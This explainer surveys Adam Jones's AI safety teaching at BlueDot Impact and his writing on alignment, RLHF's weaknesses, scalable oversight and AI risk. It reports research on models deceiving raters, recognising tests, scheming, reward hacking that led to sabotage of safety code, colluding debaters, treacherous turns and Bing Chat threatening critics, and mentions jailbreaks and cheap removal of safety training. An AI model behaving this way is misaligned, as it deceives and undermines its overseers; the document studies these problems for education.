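# Adam Jones's explainers on AI alignment and governance

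## Who is Adam Jones, and how did he teach AI safety?

Adam Jones is a software engineer who writes introductions to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. He led the AI safety courses at BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work in the field, and wrote several of his explainers as reading for those courses. He now works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

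For a long time, BlueDot ran its courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. Jones mostly taught AI alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to try to do what their creators intend. AI governance is the work of using law, company policy and international agreement to shape how people build and use those systems. According to BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, the organisation began in 2022 with alignment and had added governance and biosecurity by late 2024.

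### From software to AI safety

Jones was a programmer before he came to AI safety, and he still programs. He says developers have downloaded one of his open-source tools, a simulator for testing emails, more than a million times. In early 2025 he said he had spent two and a half years in AI safety, so he started around the middle of 2022. He led BlueDot's courses and advised the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on AI safety policy. He was still running the courses in January 2025, when he published *AI safety content you could create* (2025), but had left for Anthropic by the time BlueDot announced its new range of courses later that year.

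He works there partly on infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs. He says he wants to use the method to make models better at alignment research and at defensive tasks such as detecting pandemics. He also works on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models use outside tools and data, and is listed as a tech lead in one recorded talk on it. Longterm Wiki, an online reference, identified Anthropic as his current employer after a check of his site in March 2026.

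Jones's site covers more than AI risk. *Adam Jones's Blog*, a page on the feed reader rssed, lists more than ninety posts, including a taste test of 23 protein-powder flavours and a complaint that British banks train their customers to fall for scams. He once set himself the goal of publishing seven posts in seven days. The newest posts are about who would control powerful AI, a concern that also appears in his biography.

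### How a course worked

BlueDot publishes reviews that its staff write mainly for their own use. BlueDot Impact's *AI alignment March 2024 retro* attributes this practice to a philosophy of "working in public". As a result, outsiders can follow Jones's courses in unusual detail.

Participants were taught in cohorts, which BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews*, written by Jones in September 2024, describes as groups of five to eight with an expert facilitator. They did the readings and exercises alone, then met, usually once a week, to work through set activities. After the weeks of reading, they did a project. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the 2023 round as eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by four weeks of project work, at about four hours a week. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* was a compressed version, with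 two hours of study and a ninety-minute discussion each day.

Most of what is known about Jones's teaching comes from his *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). Participants most often singled out an activity he calls teach-swap-explain. Each person researches a different topic before the session, then pairs up with another member of the cohort. The partners explain their topics to each other and discuss both with the whole group. People liked exploring a topic in depth, and they prepared because a partner was relying on them. The activity went badly when someone came unprepared. In other sessions, participants role-played a scenario about highly capable AI, tried to break the safeguards of real models, or browsed the internal "features" that researchers have extracted from a language model.

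Jones also found that asking a group how it would improve a proposal produced better discussion than asking why the proposal might fail. Exercises in which people voted on a statement worked poorly when everyone agreed, so he looked for more controversial statements.

He revised the course after the March 2024 round. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates*, an unsigned post also listed in his blog feed, explains why. He cut the introductory "week 0" on machine learning because participants confused it with their icebreaker meeting, and moved its essentials into week 1. A new session covered adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick), machine unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its overseers). Robustness and unlearning were active research areas that the course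 had left out, while control had been in the governance week, where it did not fit well. By October, Jones was considering dropping control because nothing later in the course built on it and good readings were scarce.

The project phase changed more. In 2023 many projects had amounted to career planning. BlueDot moved to actual research because it believed that skills transfer poorly from one kind of task to another. In March 2024 it also reshuffled the cohorts so that people with similar projects could help one another. Attendance fell from 74% at the last reading session to 54% at the first project session, which facilitators attributed to moving participants out of groups that had bonded and into new ones that hadn't. From June the cohorts stayed together, and participants got templates, examples of earlier projects and explicit weekly goals.

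Some people disliked the choice of topics. A reader commenting under *How educational courses help build fields* regretted that BlueDot had removed agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and rational agency are, and considered starting a separate course on conceptual alignment. A facilitator on the June round complained that the techniques on the syllabus did not help people see how to tackle the fundamental problems. Jones reported this complaint without rebutting it.

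### Where the explainers fitted in

Jones wrote readings where he could not find adequate ones. For example, he says BlueDot wrote its own introduction to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work too complex for them to check unaided, because there was no good alternative, and that participants particularly valued it. One participant wrote in their course notes, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), that Jones's *Why are people building AI systems?* "delivers a sucker-punch" after a gentle first week. In the notes on week 2, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), the same participant credits Jones's *What is AI alignment?* with setting the week's tone and terminology.

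The core March readings were rated highly, averaging 4.35 out of 5 over 6,118 ratings. Those ratings came from people who had stayed with the course long enough to do the reading and chose to rate it. Session 2, "What is AI alignment?", covered a topic close to Jones's own speciality, but it was the only session whose readings averaged 4 or less (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). He thought the session's learning objectives were unclear and, in particular, that it left some people unsure that the course was about catastrophic risk.

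### Attendance, projects and careers

The retrospectives allow a comparison of three rounds of the alignment course.

| Round | Attended final reading session | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% | not reported |
| March 2024 | 74% | 36% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 28% |

The June retrospective gives the March attendance as 71%, without explaining the difference. Jones suspects that the extra week lowered attendance in June. He credits the stable cohorts, templates and examples for the rise in projects, but is unsure which of them mattered. He rules out the project feedback that BlueDot also tried. The figures are good evidence that more people finished, but weaker evidence of why, because several things changed at once, including the application form. BlueDot itself also hired the judges who decided which projects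 were good.

Jones also compared the March figures with the 2% to 15% of people who usually complete an eight-week online course. That comparison favors BlueDot, because anyone can sign up for most such courses, whereas BlueDot selected its participants and had them meet weekly with people who would notice if they were absent. BlueDot's own pandemics course, where 62% attended the final reading session and 25% submitted projects, is a fairer comparison, and the March alignment course still did better.

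None of this measures what BlueDot wants, which is more people doing useful work on AI risk. Jones acknowledges this, saying that even with perfect information about graduates' careers, BlueDot would have to work out how much it had contributed, and that careers move slowly. The most direct attempt is a May 2024 follow-up by Dewi Erwan, listed on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* as "2022 AI Alignment Course: 5→37% working on AI safety". Of the people who took the 2022 course, 18 were working on AI safety at the start and 123 about two years later. BlueDot compared graduates' survey answers with the career plans they had stated in 2022, and estimated that 20 of the 105 newcomers, about 6% of the cohort, would not have been in the field without the course. That is far below the 37% in the title. For the other 85, BlueDot claims only to have sped things up or helped them do better.

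Even the figure of 20 is based on what people said about their plans, with no comparison group. The rejected applicants are a natural one. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) looked up a few of them and concluded that BlueDot should probably have let them in, because they now seemed to be trying seriously to enter AI safety or had already done so. He took this as a fault in admissions, but it also suggests that determined people enter the field without the course. The same caution applies to BlueDot's later totals of about 5,000 people trained and about 1,000 in "high-impact jobs". BlueDot defines that category itself, and it may include people who held such jobs before they enrolled.

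Admissions were hard to get right. Among those accepted in March, applicants BlueDot had marked "strong yes" were more likely to earn a facilitator's recommendation (11% against 5%), but they were hardly more likely to produce a high-quality project (14% against 12%) and attended no better. PhD students did best on projects (27%), while postdocs and professors did worst (6%). Working professionals attended most reliably and school pupils least. Jones also noticed that strong participants came disproportionately from richer countries, but he decided not to use country in selection because it seemed unfair and the cause was unclear.

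### What BlueDot offers in 2026

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, BlueDot's staff took this as proof that progress had sped up. They interviewed more than fifty experts and redesigned their courses. The new plan borrows the idea of "defence in depth" from nuclear engineering. It calls for several independent layers of protection, from preventing the training of dangerous models to adapting the economy, so that society can survive the failure of any one layer. BlueDot planned a two-hour introduction called Future of AI, then parallel courses on AGI (AI that matches people across most tasks) strategy, governance, technical safety and defensive engineering, with advanced programmes to follow.

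Posts in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) show that it runs courses in AGI Strategy and Frontier AI Governance, and a project sprint in technical AI safety. In April 2024, Jones announced rapid grants for course projects. BlueDot has given out $50,000 through a successor to those grants and wants to triple that amount. Jones's old subject is now taught mainly in the Technical AI Safety course. One graduate, in *Technical AI Safety* (2025), describes a six-week course that covers topics including training methods, evaluations and deceptive behaviour in models. Another writes in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the unit on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, changed what they were working on.

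### What he tells newcomers

Jones divides what a newcomer needs into motivation, skills and context, by which he means knowledge of the field. He thought the June course taught context very well and the other two only passably. The skills he found lacking, which have little to do with AI, were critical thinking, clear writing, and the ability to tell a good research idea from a bad one. Hiring managers told him the same. He had also noticed that strong participants wrote clear applications. This is partly circular, because clear writing helped a project score well and a "strong yes" on the application was enough to count someone as strong.

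His advice to people starting out is largely to write. *AI safety content you could create* lists articles he wanted to exist. It asks for explanations of dangers other than misalignment, for end-to-end plans (he had looked for some and found none very clear or plausible), and for case studies, such as how Norway lined up the incentives to save its oil money, or why countries dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals so quickly and with climate change so slowly. He complains that existing accounts are too long and seldom cover how the lessons would apply to AI. For beginners he suggests something smaller, a plain definition of a term that insiders use without explaining, such as "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and break a task into steps. He calls definitions slightly less important than the rest but a good "low-stakes entrypoint". He also warns that publicity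 about the power at stake in AI could encourage people to race for it.

Jones also explains the views of people he thinks are wrong. *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI* (2025) summarises a talk by LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that large language models will lead to human-level AI. According to Jones, LeCun has four main complaints about these models: they need far more examples than a person does; they learn from text, which carries less raw data than the senses; they predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they must pick a single right path among exponentially many; and they use as much computation on easy problems as on hard ones. LeCun would rather build a system that proposes actions, predicts their results with a model of the world, and scores those results against both a task and a safety objective. Jones notes that LeCun doesn't say in the talk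 how the two scores would be combined. Jones states at the top that he disagrees with LeCun, but he keeps his objections out of the summary and argues them in a separate post. He also had Google's Gemini model check the summary for fairness. That check is weak evidence that the summary is fair, but the later post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* refers readers to it for a longer account.

In his other January 2025 post, *Policymakers don't have access to paywalled articles*, Jones says that staff in several US and UK government departments, the EU and the UN often cannot open the academic papers they need. He had heard of a chief scientific adviser who relied on Sci-Hub, a pirate library, and of a minister's office that took on interns partly for their university logins. Jones says that relying on think tanks to digest research for officials adds delay, that few think tanks cover catastrophic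 AI risk, and that officials who cannot see the original cannot catch a bad summary. He wants researchers to post their work openly, on a preprint server or a blog, to write in plain English, and to cite sources that anyone can open.

His evidence is anecdotal and much of it is second-hand, though he had worked with several government teams. Readers of *Policymakers don't have access to paywalled articles* added more anecdotes. One said that officials in an unnamed US department went without a useful industry newsletter because they would have had to pay for it themselves. Another reader suggested asking the publisher for free copies, but was told that federal rules generally forbid gifts worth more than $20.

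A third reader asked how big the problem is, given that so much AI research appears on free preprint servers. Jones agreed that it is "less of an issue for technical AI papers". He was concerned about governance researchers, especially those from other academic fields, who seemed set on publishing in journals that policymakers cannot read. He added that he might see this more than most people do, because BlueDot attracted so many people who were early in a career change and looking for somewhere to publish.

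## How does he explain alignment and the limits of human feedback?

Jones (2024) begins *What is AI alignment?*, a course reading BlueDot Impact published that March, with the aim of "making AI go well". He thinks this aim is too broad and informal to work on directly, so he divides it into five problems. Alignment is the problem of "making AI systems try to do what their creators intend them to do". Capabilities work makes systems better at whatever they are trying to do. Moral philosophy is the problem of working out which intentions would be good. Governance deters people from building or using AI harmfully. Resilience prepares everything else to cope with the harm that still occurs, for instance by fixing the software that AI-assisted hackers would attack.

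Jones distinguishes alignment, which concerns what a system tries to do, from capabilities, which concern how well it does it. A house-price estimator that aims at accurate prices but still loses its owner a lot of money has a capability problem. A medical classifier that looks for rulers in photographs, because doctors tend to photograph suspicious growths beside one, has an alignment problem. Jones concedes that the line is often hard to draw with language models. A better prompt can get much better answers from the same model, so a poor answer may mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it was trying to do something else.

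The five problems also overlap. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety restrictions. Jones counts it as an alignment failure, because the creators meant the model to follow their instructions and it didn't. It is also a governance failure, since nothing deterred the person who wrote the prompt, and a resilience failure if the answer can do serious damage. The division is useful because it shows that one incident can have several remedies, only one of which is to change the model.

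Jones lists ten other definitions of alignment, some of which would classify particular systems differently. The researcher Richard Ngo wants AI systems to "pursue goals that match human values or interests". A system that faithfully helps its maker commit fraud fails that test but passes Jones's, which leaves the fraud to governance and moral philosophy. Ryan Greenblatt, writing about a specific context, asks only that models not be "scheming", or secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. A chatbot that flatters its users could meet Greenblatt's standard and fail Jones's. Jones's definition has the practical advantage that people can test for it without settling ethics first.

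### True goal, proxy goal, learned goal

Jones shows where alignment can fail with the example of someone whose true goal, X, is to make their company valuable. A computer can't optimise "valuable", so the person gives the AI a measurable substitute, X', such as making the share price go up. Training then produces a system whose behaviour may imply another goal, X'', such as getting journalists to report that the share price has gone up.

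If the system hacks the stock exchange to raise the price, it achieves X' without advancing X. Jones calls this outer misalignment because the person specified the wrong goal. If the system instead hires journalists to write about a rise that never happened, it fails to achieve even X'. This is inner misalignment. Good news stories and a rising price went together in training, and the system learned to pursue the stories. His simpler example is an AI rewarded for solving mazes. Every training maze has its exit at the bottom right, so the AI learns to head for that corner and gets stuck there when a later maze has its exit somewhere else.

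Jones has doubts about the scheme. Researchers classify the same failure differently, and some failures are both outer and inner. It is also unclear how closely a trained system's behaviour follows its reward function. Supporters of shard theory, a research programme on how rewards shape what a system comes to value, would pick a reward for the values it instils, even if that reward describes the goal poorly. And developers can turn a language model into an agent by prompting it repeatedly and connecting it to tools, without writing down a reward for the agent's task, so it is hard to say what X' would be. He keeps the distinction because people in the field use it. It is still in use, for example in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the syllabus of an AI safety group at MIT, which has separate units on outer and inner alignment.

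One reader objected in the comments that X isn't the person's true goal either. People want a valuable company because they want financial security, or to prove themselves better than their peers, or to improve the world in some way, and the reader argued that a properly aligned AI would have to account for this. The diagram still works, since a deeper goal can always replace X. The objection is a bigger problem for the definition, because "what their creators intend" could mean the instruction or the motive behind it, and a system that serves the motive may have to override the instruction.

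### How human feedback trains a model

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains that developers learn the reward from people's judgments because nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from a chatbot. Kirgis (2025), in *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. A model that already follows instructions produces pairs of answers to the same prompts. Human annotators mark the answer they prefer in each pair, using the developer's criteria. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

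The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, as a draft textbook's *Chapter 12* notes. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit raters' actual choices.

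The fourth step can turn a slight preference among the raters into a strong one in the finished model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correct but unwelcome one. The reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and in theory the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of the flattering answer by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, that factor is about 58. A model that originally gave the two answers equally often would then give the flattering one 98% of the time.

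Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. He called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to people, and said developers can't run RLHF for long before the model being trained learns to game the reward model. In Jones's terms, raters' approval is an X', and a large gap between X and X' is outer misalignment.

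### Seven weaknesses

BlueDot Impact published its longest piece on the subject, *Problems with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF) for AI safety*, in 2024 under its own name, not Jones's. In it, BlueDot lists seven weaknesses of RLHF and concludes that the method will probably be inadequate for models much more powerful than those of the time.

Three of these limits come from the people who give the feedback. Good ratings are hard to collect at scale because annotators may be careless or unrepresentative, and a few may poison the data on purpose. Some outputs are too complicated for anyone to rate properly. Raters also reward what they like to hear, which produces sycophancy. BlueDot cites research by Anthropic in which language models repeated users' mistakes and gave up correct answers when users challenged them.

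Later evidence on sycophancy supports BlueDot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. The update had done well in trials with users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The same year, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, 1,604 participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. The researchers didn't test what had caused the flattery, but they showed that asking users which answer is better will not remove it.

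Complicated outputs are a separate problem, and the evidence is more worrying because RLHF seems to make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The training hardly improved the answers, but people approved wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The paper is now core reading in MAIA's *Week 2*. The models were small and the checkers had little time, though annotators who work through thousands of comparisons are usually short of time too.

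Some critics think better raters would not be enough. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue that feedback methods cannot capture the complexity of human ethics, whether the feedback comes from people or from AI. They do not test this claim experimentally, and much of their argument belongs to moral philosophy in Jones's division.

Two further weaknesses concern what a model may learn to do when it is under observation. A model with "situational awareness" could tell training from deployment. It might then behave well in training, where people are rating it, and pursue other goals afterwards. BlueDot illustrates deception with three cases that deserve separate treatment:

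- A simulated robot hand, which OpenAI was training to grasp a ball, learned to hover between the ball and the camera. From the evaluators' angle it seemed to have succeeded, and they rewarded it. This is a true failure of human feedback.
- In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, OpenAI's agent hit the same targets over and over without finishing the course, and scored 20% higher on average than human players. The reward was the game's own score. No human judged the boat, so nobody was deceived, and the case is better described as outer misalignment.
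- Cicero, Meta's system for the strategy game Diplomacy, broke alliances and gave other players false information. BlueDot says this happened despite RLHF for honesty, but Meta had trained Cicero's dialogue mainly by having it imitate human players. The case shows that a model can deceive, and tells us little about RLHF.

When BlueDot wrote, situational awareness was mostly a prediction. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model picked out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues examined whether models act on such knowledge. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert action, and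 its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models misbehaved less when their reasoning mentioned being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they recognised the test, as BlueDot had feared.

Reward hacking, the general name for tricks like the boat's, has also turned out to matter more than the early examples suggested. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also developed bad behaviour that nobody had trained. When asked to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well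 in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers had chosen environments that were open to cheating, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for ordinary models. One remedy supports Jones's doubts about the reward function, because it changed the model's behaviour without changing the reward. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

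The last two weaknesses BlueDot lists are about how shallow the training is. Users keep finding jailbreaks. One user got Discord's chatbot Clyde to give a recipe for napalm by asking for it as a grandmother's bedtime story. And when a company releases a model for anyone to download, others can strip out the safety training. One team did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, and a project on BlueDot's course did it in half an hour for free. BlueDot considered models of that size too weak to help much with serious attacks, but said the danger would grow with later models.

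### Helping people judge harder work

In *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?*, which BlueDot Impact also published in March 2024, Jones argues that simple feedback fails when people can't judge outputs accurately or at the scale that training needs. This can lead to deception and sycophancy without any malice in the model, because raters who can't tell a correct answer from one that merely agrees with them will reward both. Leike illustrates the problem with a graph in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks that models can do keeps rising, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Scalable oversight tries to raise that second line, and Jones introduces five techniques, though he says two are only arguably examples of it.

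Task decomposition breaks a job into pieces that people can check. Checking a summary of a book would normally mean reading the whole book, so OpenAI had a model summarise short passages, then combine those summaries into summaries of longer sections, and so on up to the book. A developer can also train the model on the finished result so that it learns to do the whole task in one step. Task decomposition assumes that complex tasks can be divided into simple ones. Jones reports that by early 2024 there was little safety research on the direct approach, because many tasks can't be divided this way in practice.

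In recursive reward modelling, an AI assistant helps the human rater. Jones's example is an AI that must follow Wikipedia's style manual, which is more than 50,000 words long. Few raters know the manual, but an assistant could find the relevant rules and point out likely errors. The better ratings train a better model, which can then assist with the next round. However, an assistant's mistakes can pass into the ratings and then into the next model.

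There is some evidence that assistance works. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing it on tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current models cannot. People who answered exam and reading questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they had done without it. A deliberately misleading chatbot, rather than a merely unreliable one, would have been a harder test.

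In Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and an AI uses them to compare outputs, so humans don't have to rate each one. Anthropic published the method in 2022 and used it to train Claude. AI feedback is cheap enough to cover far more cases, but it depends on how the AI interprets the principles. Jones notes that models trained this way still misbehave, though less than comparable ones.

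In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner. A city unsure about charging drivers to enter the centre could have one copy of a model argue for the charge and another argue against it. The judge might then only have to settle a narrower question, such as how much lost business a given gain in public health is worth. Jones sees three ways this could fail. The more persuasive side may be wrong, as when tobacco companies convinced much of the public that smoking was harmless. A correct argument may be too complex to break into parts that a judge can follow. The debaters may also collude, such as by taking turns to win if the developer rewards them for reaching a clear verdict.

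Experiments on debate have given mixed results. In a 2022 paper that BlueDot included in its podcast *AI Safety Fundamentals*, Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer to hard reading questions, followed by a round of counter-arguments. People did no better with the arguments than without them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 paper by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, found that human judges reached 88% accuracy with a debate, against 60% without one. The judges could not read the story they were asked about, but the debaters could, and could quote from it with a mark showing that the quotation was genuine. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra information. Such marks will help little with questions that have no agreed text to quote.

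Oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between overseer and AI grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated how oversight would fare at a gap of about 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of that size means about ten wins for every loss. Oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in the other three games, even with a chain of intermediate models as overseers. Toy games are only a rough guide to real supervision. One response to these results is to ask for a more complete safety argument before relying on debate. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on planning this research, takes a case for safety built around debate and breaks it into assumptions that researchers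 can prove or test one at a time.

In weak-to-strong generalisation, the last technique Jones covers, researchers assume the feedback will be poor and study what a strong model learns from it. OpenAI's researchers used answers from GPT-2, many of them wrong, to train the far larger GPT-4 base model. GPT-4 ended up more accurate than GPT-2. Jones explains that GPT-4 already had the knowledge from its earlier training, and the weak labels only drew it out. The results varied a good deal by task, and were poor for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what RLHF needs a reward model to do.

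### Beyond better feedback

Jones warns that even perfect feedback would not fix inner misalignment. Perfect raters would have approved every run of the AI that headed for the bottom right of the maze, because the exit was always there in training. No set of training examples covers everything a general system will encounter later.

For this reason BlueDot Impact also covers methods that do not rely on ratings, in an older overview of alignment approaches that doesn't carry Jones's name either. Researchers working on transparency try to read a model's knowledge and plans from its internals, which could expose a model that behaves well only to hide its intentions. Others run training experiments to learn how models generalise, so that developers can predict when a model will learn to head for the corner instead of the exit. Agent foundations is mathematical work that BlueDot dropped from its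 course. The argument for it is an analogy with rockets, which nobody could launch safely without physics, but some of its most prominent advocates gave it up because progress was too slow. Under "bootstrapping", each aligned AI would help people to align a slightly more capable one. BlueDot warns that parts of the overview may be out of date. It quotes OpenAI's admission that no known solution would keep working as AI improved.

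The overview also uses researcher Paul Christiano's idea of an "alignment tax", the extra money, lost performance or delay that comes from insisting that a system be aligned. Technical research can lower this tax, and governance can make companies more willing and able to accept it.

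## Which dangers does he see, and which remain if AI does what its makers intend?

Misalignment is only one of the dangers Jones writes about. *What risks does AI pose?* (Jones, 2024) also covers harms that AI already causes, catastrophes it might help bring about, and several ways people could lose control of it. Jones wrote the overview as a course reading for BlueDot Impact and drew heavily on earlier academic surveys, so many of its arguments are other people's.

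### Harms now and harms to come

Some existing harms are mistakes. A driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian another six metres. A British health chatbot told users who might have been having a heart attack not to get treatment, and when a doctor complained, the company called the doctor a "Twitter troll". Jones adds that such mistakes are hard to prove because people trust computers too readily, most models' answers come with no usable explanation of how they were reached, and courts examine software less closely than human procedures.

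Other harms can occur without a malfunction. Hiring software learns the prejudices in old records. Recommender systems can promote whatever provokes outrage, though Jones notes debate over how much this makes people more extreme. Developers train models on copyrighted work without permission, and the contractors who label disturbing material are often badly paid. Jones also warns that harmless data can become dangerous when laws or governments change. The Nazis identified many Jews from church and tax records compiled for other purposes.

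Jones's list of catastrophes begins with bioterrorism. He reprints a passage about researchers who, in 2022, altered a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, though these were designs that someone would still have had to make. He also cites two studies on biological weapons that seem to disagree. RAND, a research institute, found that chatbots with their safety training intact added little to what was already on the internet. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere found that, in under an hour, models without that training helped people gather the key information for making the 1918 influenza virus. Both findings can be true because the studies tested different models. Neither shows whether those people could have made the virus.

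AI could also make war more likely. A country that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to strike first. That reason would weaken if AI could find a rival's missile submarines, guide strikes onto its mobile launchers or improve missile defences. Jones notes that sceptics doubt drones could search so much ocean with short-lived batteries and limited sensors. But AI could also raise the risk without affecting nuclear weapons. If it made one country's economy or army grow very quickly, a rival might attack while it still had a chance.

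### How people could lose control

Jones's account of gradual loss of control follows Paul Christiano's. Companies give AI a few tasks, then whole jobs, and eventually let it run firms and government institutions, because each step benefits them. They give it goals that are easy to measure, but a system told to raise a company's share price might do so by defrauding customers and falsifying the accounts. People oversee the systems less and less because oversight is expensive and the systems' strategies are hard to follow. Even when people notice problems, they may keep a system running for fear of falling behind. Microsoft similarly launched its Bing Chat early although OpenAI had warned about inaccurate and unhinged answers. Eventually too much goes wrong for anyone to fix, even though no AI has tried to seize power.

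Jones cites the British Post Office against the common objection that people wouldn't put faulty or incomprehensible systems in charge. The Post Office introduced buggy accounting software in the late 1990s and prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches over false losses that the software reported. Of these, 236 went to prison, and the prosecutions led to at least four suicides. The Post Office was still fighting in court in 2019. The case shows that an institution can trust bad software over its own people for decades, even with courts to check it. It is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because judges and then Parliament eventually overturned convictions. Jones's scenario requires AI to be running so much of society that nobody could make such a correction.

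People could also lose control of AI suddenly. An AI that can improve itself gets better at making the next improvement, which might produce an "intelligence explosion" too fast for people to react to. Jones points out that this would be dangerous even if someone stayed in control, because that person or group would gain enormous power.

In both cases an AI might also try to take over. Whatever its goal, it is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, acquires resources and keeps its power, and people may be an obstacle to all three. It might therefore behave well only until it was strong enough to win, which researchers call a treacherous turn. Jones says it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training leads to such systems, but he thinks reinforcement learning on real-world actions makes them more likely. He mentions that Bing Chat sometimes threatened its critics. It had no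 means of hurting them and no clear goals, so the example is weak evidence about takeover, though it shows that an AI may not need a plan to act dangerously.

### What alignment would leave unsolved

In January 2025 Jones published *Alignment Is Not All You Need*, an essay about what could still go wrong if AI did what its makers intended. He assumes that within a few years AI may be able to do what most remote workers can, and says the essay probably isn't for anyone who rejects that assumption.

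Jones thinks solving misalignment would still leave three problems: coordination, the distribution of power, and the economy. He writes that people in AI safety usually divide the risks into malfunctions, misuse and misalignment. They expect malfunctions to fade as systems get better, and think society can handle most misuse with existing defences, which AI will strengthen. That leaves misalignment as the hard problem, so it is easy to assume that solving it would nearly finish the job and to overlook the other three. He suspects those three get less attention partly because AI companies and governments have shaped the debate, and find it awkward to write about risks in which they are the "baddies".

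The coordination problem is that developers might not align their AI even if they know how. The first to deploy advanced AI gains so much that everyone is tempted to rush, and a careful company that slows down may lose to a careless one. No single country's laws can fix this, because companies in several countries are building the most capable models. An international agreement would be slow to negotiate, tempting to break and hard to enforce. Jones saw some hope in compute governance, which means governing AI by controlling the specialised chips it needs, but little practical action on it.

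Even if countries coordinate and every AI in use obeys its makers, Jones worries about who those makers are. Industrial Revolution machines made workers more productive, but advanced AI might replace them. Whoever controlled it would then control most of what the world can produce. They could build better weapons than anyone else, outcompete other economies and dictate policy, and no regulator could easily enforce rules against them. Yann LeCun proposes giving everyone access, but Jones says this depends on the first developer being nice enough to share. Even if the models were published, whoever had the most chips could make the most use of them.

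The economic problem would remain even if the winner were generous. If AI does every job, people have nothing to bargain with. Jones is impatient with the usual answer, a universal basic income, because few of its supporters explain why a government would keep paying people it doesn't need, or why the United States would share its wealth with Russia and China. He borrows the term "intelligence curse" from his colleague Luke Drago, who later developed the idea with Rudolf Laine in *Intelligence Curse*. They compare AI to oil because governments that live off natural resources often neglect their citizens, and AI could give every government a source of wealth that doesn't depend on its people.

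Jones also rejects the hope that new kinds of work will replace the lost jobs, because AI could do the new work too, including writing its own prompts better than people can. Markets for handmade goods exist but support very few people. Manual work might last a little longer, until AI speeds up robotics, but everyone who had lost an office job would be competing for it, and wages would collapse.

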